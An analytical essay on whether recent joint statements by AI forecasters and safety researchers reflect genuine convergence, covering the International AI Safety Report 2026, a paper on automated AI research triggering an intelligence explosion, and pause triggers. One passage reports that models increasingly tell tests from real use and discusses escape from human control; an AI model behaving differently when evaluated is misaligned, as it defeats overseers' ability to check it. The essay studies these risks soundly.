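Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that their view would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They had already acknowledged in an earlier post that their whole thesis might be wrong, so they had not changed their minds, but critics now know what would count against it.

The six policy points are firmer. The group wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their safety measures, regular evaluations of AI systems by independent auditors, and human control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, although Kapoor and Narayanan expected obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to hold it back. Someone who opposed compulsory disclosure couldn't have signed this list, but nothing in the essay suggests that any of the signatories had opposed it. They wrote that they had "found" they had more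 in common than one might expect, which suggests that they mostly discovered existing agreement as they drafted the essay.

Some important disputes remain. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think that aligning strong AGI is essential because other ways of controlling it will fail as it surpasses people. Kapoor and Narayanan trust those other controls more. The two sides also disagree about how well a high test score indicates an AI system's usefulness at work.

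In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027*. The joint essay instead lists claims that follow from both views, because a date for strong AGI halfway between the two sides' forecasts would have satisfied nobody. The group also planned to develop measurements that would show early which view was right, and these could narrow the dispute more than the list.

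### A report with over a hundred contributors

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm. The series began after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. People on both sides of the previous dispute contributed to the report. Kapoor belonged to the writing group, Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers, and Lifland reviewed the text informally. The sceptic Thomas Dietterich was also a senior adviser.

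The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report in the series. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and senior advisers. Governments and international bodies choose the members of a separate advisory panel, which comments on drafts. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups reviewed a combined version. The writers took up their comments "where appropriate".

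If the panel can't agree, the chair decides what the report will say. Panel members who still object can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's notice about the *International AI Safety Report* series still mentioned this option in July 2025. Writers and senior advisers don't have it under the rules, so the absence of a footnote doesn't show that Kapoor or Hinton agrees with a given sentence. The report also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio. Being named as a contributor is therefore a much weaker commitment than signing the common-ground essay.

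The report's main statement about the years to 2030 is that progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically". This excludes almost nothing except AI getting worse. Agreement on the statement is clearly not evidence of convergence, because it doesn't specify how plausible each outcome is, and someone who gives a plateau an 80% chance can accept it as readily as someone who gives dramatic acceleration 80%.

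It may still be the right sentence for this kind of report. Under the rules, the writers must state where experts disagree and why, and must not recommend policies. If experts really expect anything from a plateau to an explosion, a narrower forecast would misrepresent them. The fuller discussion also includes four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which give readers more specific claims to dispute.

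The writers make stronger claims about the present. They state that current systems lack the abilities to escape human control permanently, and that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use. Someone who thought an irreversible loss of control was already possible would reject the first claim, and someone who trusted safety tests completely would find the second hard to accept. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so the writers couldn't consider the Hugging Face break-in.

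### What the intelligence explosion paper claims

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper on whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion by automating AI research. They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

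These people work for rival companies and institutions, but they aren't opponents in the way Kapoor and Kokotajlo are. The group doesn't include LeCun, for example. At least eight of the 22 also had a role in the International AI Safety Report, so the two texts are not independent evidence of what experts think.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) mainly argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that "preliminary evidence" suggests an explosion driven by better software is possible, but that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the threshold needed to start one. They think newer systems are probably approaching that threshold. The abstract is firmer about future automation, describing AI as on track to automate most AI research within a few years, whereas the main text predicts "much more substantial automation" and recommends taking full automation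 seriously.

Other accounts state some of the paper's claims more strongly. The table compares the paper with Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026), 정's Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (2026), and the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary, which has the same title as the paper.

| Subject | The paper | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there will be an explosion | Automating AI research could trigger one | AI models that automate their own improvement "will create" one (Olson) |
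| Research projects that take people months | "Some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate them by mid-2028 | The researchers think AI could automate most of them within two years (정) |
| Limits on progress | Policymakers "should consider" limiting how much capabilities can grow in a given period | Policymakers should urgently prioritise steps such as a speed limit on capabilities (the Centre's summary) |

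Olson does add that the researchers consider an explosion far from certain, and Stan keeps the word "tentative".

The hedges matter because the calculation behind the paper's most dramatic figure could easily give a different result. Once AI does all the research, better AI means a larger and better research workforce, which can produce still better AI. But new ideas become harder to find. In the paper's model, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much extra research labour helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β, called r, is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

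Chan and colleagues take their estimates from a study of three areas of AI research, where the central values of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

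In two of the three areas, however, the 90% range for r extends below 1. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, then r is 0.8, which is within both ranges. Each doubling would then take about 15% longer than the last. Nine doublings would take over six years, by which time progress would have slowed to less than a third of its original speed. Someone who believes r is 1.4 and someone who believes it is 0.8 can both agree that an explosion is possible, given the preliminary evidence.

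The model also leaves out other obstacles, which Chan and colleagues discuss separately. An explosion driven by software alone may be impossible if the experiments needed to improve AI require ever more computing power as models grow. They describe the evidence on this as mixed. They also note that training a leading model can take three months or more, and that nobody has direct evidence of how much this would slow progress.

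The prediction of much more automation is a substantive claim, since it would be wrong if AI's share of the research stopped growing. But it's hard to identify any of the 22 signatories who would have rejected it before drafting began. By 2023, Hinton and Bengio had already stopped believing that such AI was decades away. The paper therefore seems to record earlier changes of mind more than it produced new ones.

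The firm policy demands are that governments urgently obtain more information about automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects. The measures that would burden companies most, including compulsory reporting and limits on capabilities, are listed as things policymakers "should consider", so Pachocki and Clark could sign without committing OpenAI or Anthropic to any particular limit.

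### Separating evidence from extrapolation

The same month, members of the UN's scientific panel on AI spoke at an event in New York. AFP asked them about claims such as Jacob Coxon's that AI could kill everyone within a few years. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said it was important to work out what scientists do and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa complained that people treat the risk either as the end of everything or as unimportant.

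Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, distinguished between what scientists know about the risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% could accept this distinction without lowering their estimate, although AFP presented the remarks as a warning against apocalyptic rhetoric.

His distinction applies to the paper he helped write. According to Anthropic, AI did 26% of the company's research work in August 2026 with people supervising only from a distance, up from 1% in March. This figure is a measurement, though the company was measuring its own work. The forecast that AI will automate months-long projects by mid-2028 extrapolates a trend, and predicting an intelligence explosion requires further assumptions about r and computing power. The possibility that the explosion ends in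 human extinction, which the paper mentions as an extreme case, depends on still more assumptions. Two experts could agree on the 26% figure and disagree about any of the later steps.

Almost everyone would agree that scientists should separate evidence from speculation, so agreement on Bengio's principle isn't a sign of convergence. The principle could help experts find the step at which they start to disagree, if the panel's reports show where this happens. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report didn't. The panel has 40 members, but its report presented a consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain how it handles minority views, publish competing positions and use calibrated language for uncertainty.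 The UN's climate panel, for example, uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%.

The rule for approving a text also affects how strong its claims can be. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI progress will accelerate dramatically by 2030 at 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70%. If everyone has to agree, the strongest lower limit they can state is "at least 2%". If seven votes are enough, they can state "at least 10%", and the other three can explain their objections in a footnote. Readers would learn more from the second version, but fewer experts would endorse it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a similar rule for the panel's annual report, with approval by two thirds of an advisory council and footnotes for dissent.

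### Why different estimates can support the same measure

Policy advisers sometimes look for "low-regret" measures, which would make sense whichever forecast proves right. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes 23 such proposals from the think tank IFP on automated AI research. Kapoor and colleagues similarly described many actions as sensible in any possible future.

A simple calculation shows how this works. A measure is worth taking if it costs less than the risk multiplied by the share of that risk it would remove and by the size of the loss. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe would be 100,000 times the cost of a rule that makes companies report on their automated research. The rule would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred, while a long pause in AI development would prevent one in five but cost 1,000 times as much. For the risk, the table uses each group's median estimate of existential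 catastrophe at the end of the 2023 project, 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. The other numbers are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Expected benefit at 20% | Expected benefit at 0.12% | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | 1 | 200 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| Long pause | 1,000 | 4,000 | 24 | 5% |

Both people should support the reporting rule, but only the worried one should support the pause. Their agreement on the rule doesn't show that their estimates have moved closer, since each could have decided to support it alone. Reporting and audits also help against ordinary faults and misuse, so even someone who put the risk of extinction at zero could want them.

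The calculation also shows why a person's risk estimate doesn't settle their view of a pause. One skeptic in the 2023 project considered even a 1% risk of a disaster on that scale far too high. Someone who thought the loss was 100 times as large as in the example would favour the pause at any risk above 0.05%, which includes the skeptics' 0.12%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might still oppose a pause because they expect rival countries to carry on. If they thought the pause would prevent only one catastrophe in a hundred, its expected benefit would fall from 4,000 to 200, well below its cost.

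People also disagree about how much harm delaying AI would do. Someone who expects AI to bring medical cures years earlier will count the lives lost to a delay, while someone who expects slow progress anyway may think the harm is smaller. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

### Agreeing to be able to pause

Preparing for a pause requires giving up much less than pausing does, so more people can support it. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked for tools to pace AI research, not for a slowdown. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest developing options to pause specific research in data centres. They want governments to prepare such measures and activate them as evidence emerges, but they don't specify what evidence would be enough. In a note, they concede that it is "tricky" to define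 an intelligence explosion precisely.

Unless they agree on a trigger, experts who worry about the risks of AI and experts who doubt them can support the same preparations while planning to use them in very different circumstances. The worried experts might want to pause when AI does half of a company's research, and the doubtful ones only after a disaster.

A more informative text would specify the trigger. For example, signatories could agree to support a pause in automated AI research if software efficiency started doubling in less than two months, compared with about 4.5 months now. In the paper's model, this would happen about a year after full automation if r is near 1.4, and never if r is 0.8. The doubter could therefore sign without expecting to have to support a pause, and the worried expert would gain a promise of support in the situation they fear most.

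Such a promise would commit the doubter to an action they might reject today, so it would pass the test even though neither person had changed their estimate. It would also be harder to keep than to sign, because if doubling times fell below two months, the doubter might decide the measurement was wrong or the faster progress was harmless.
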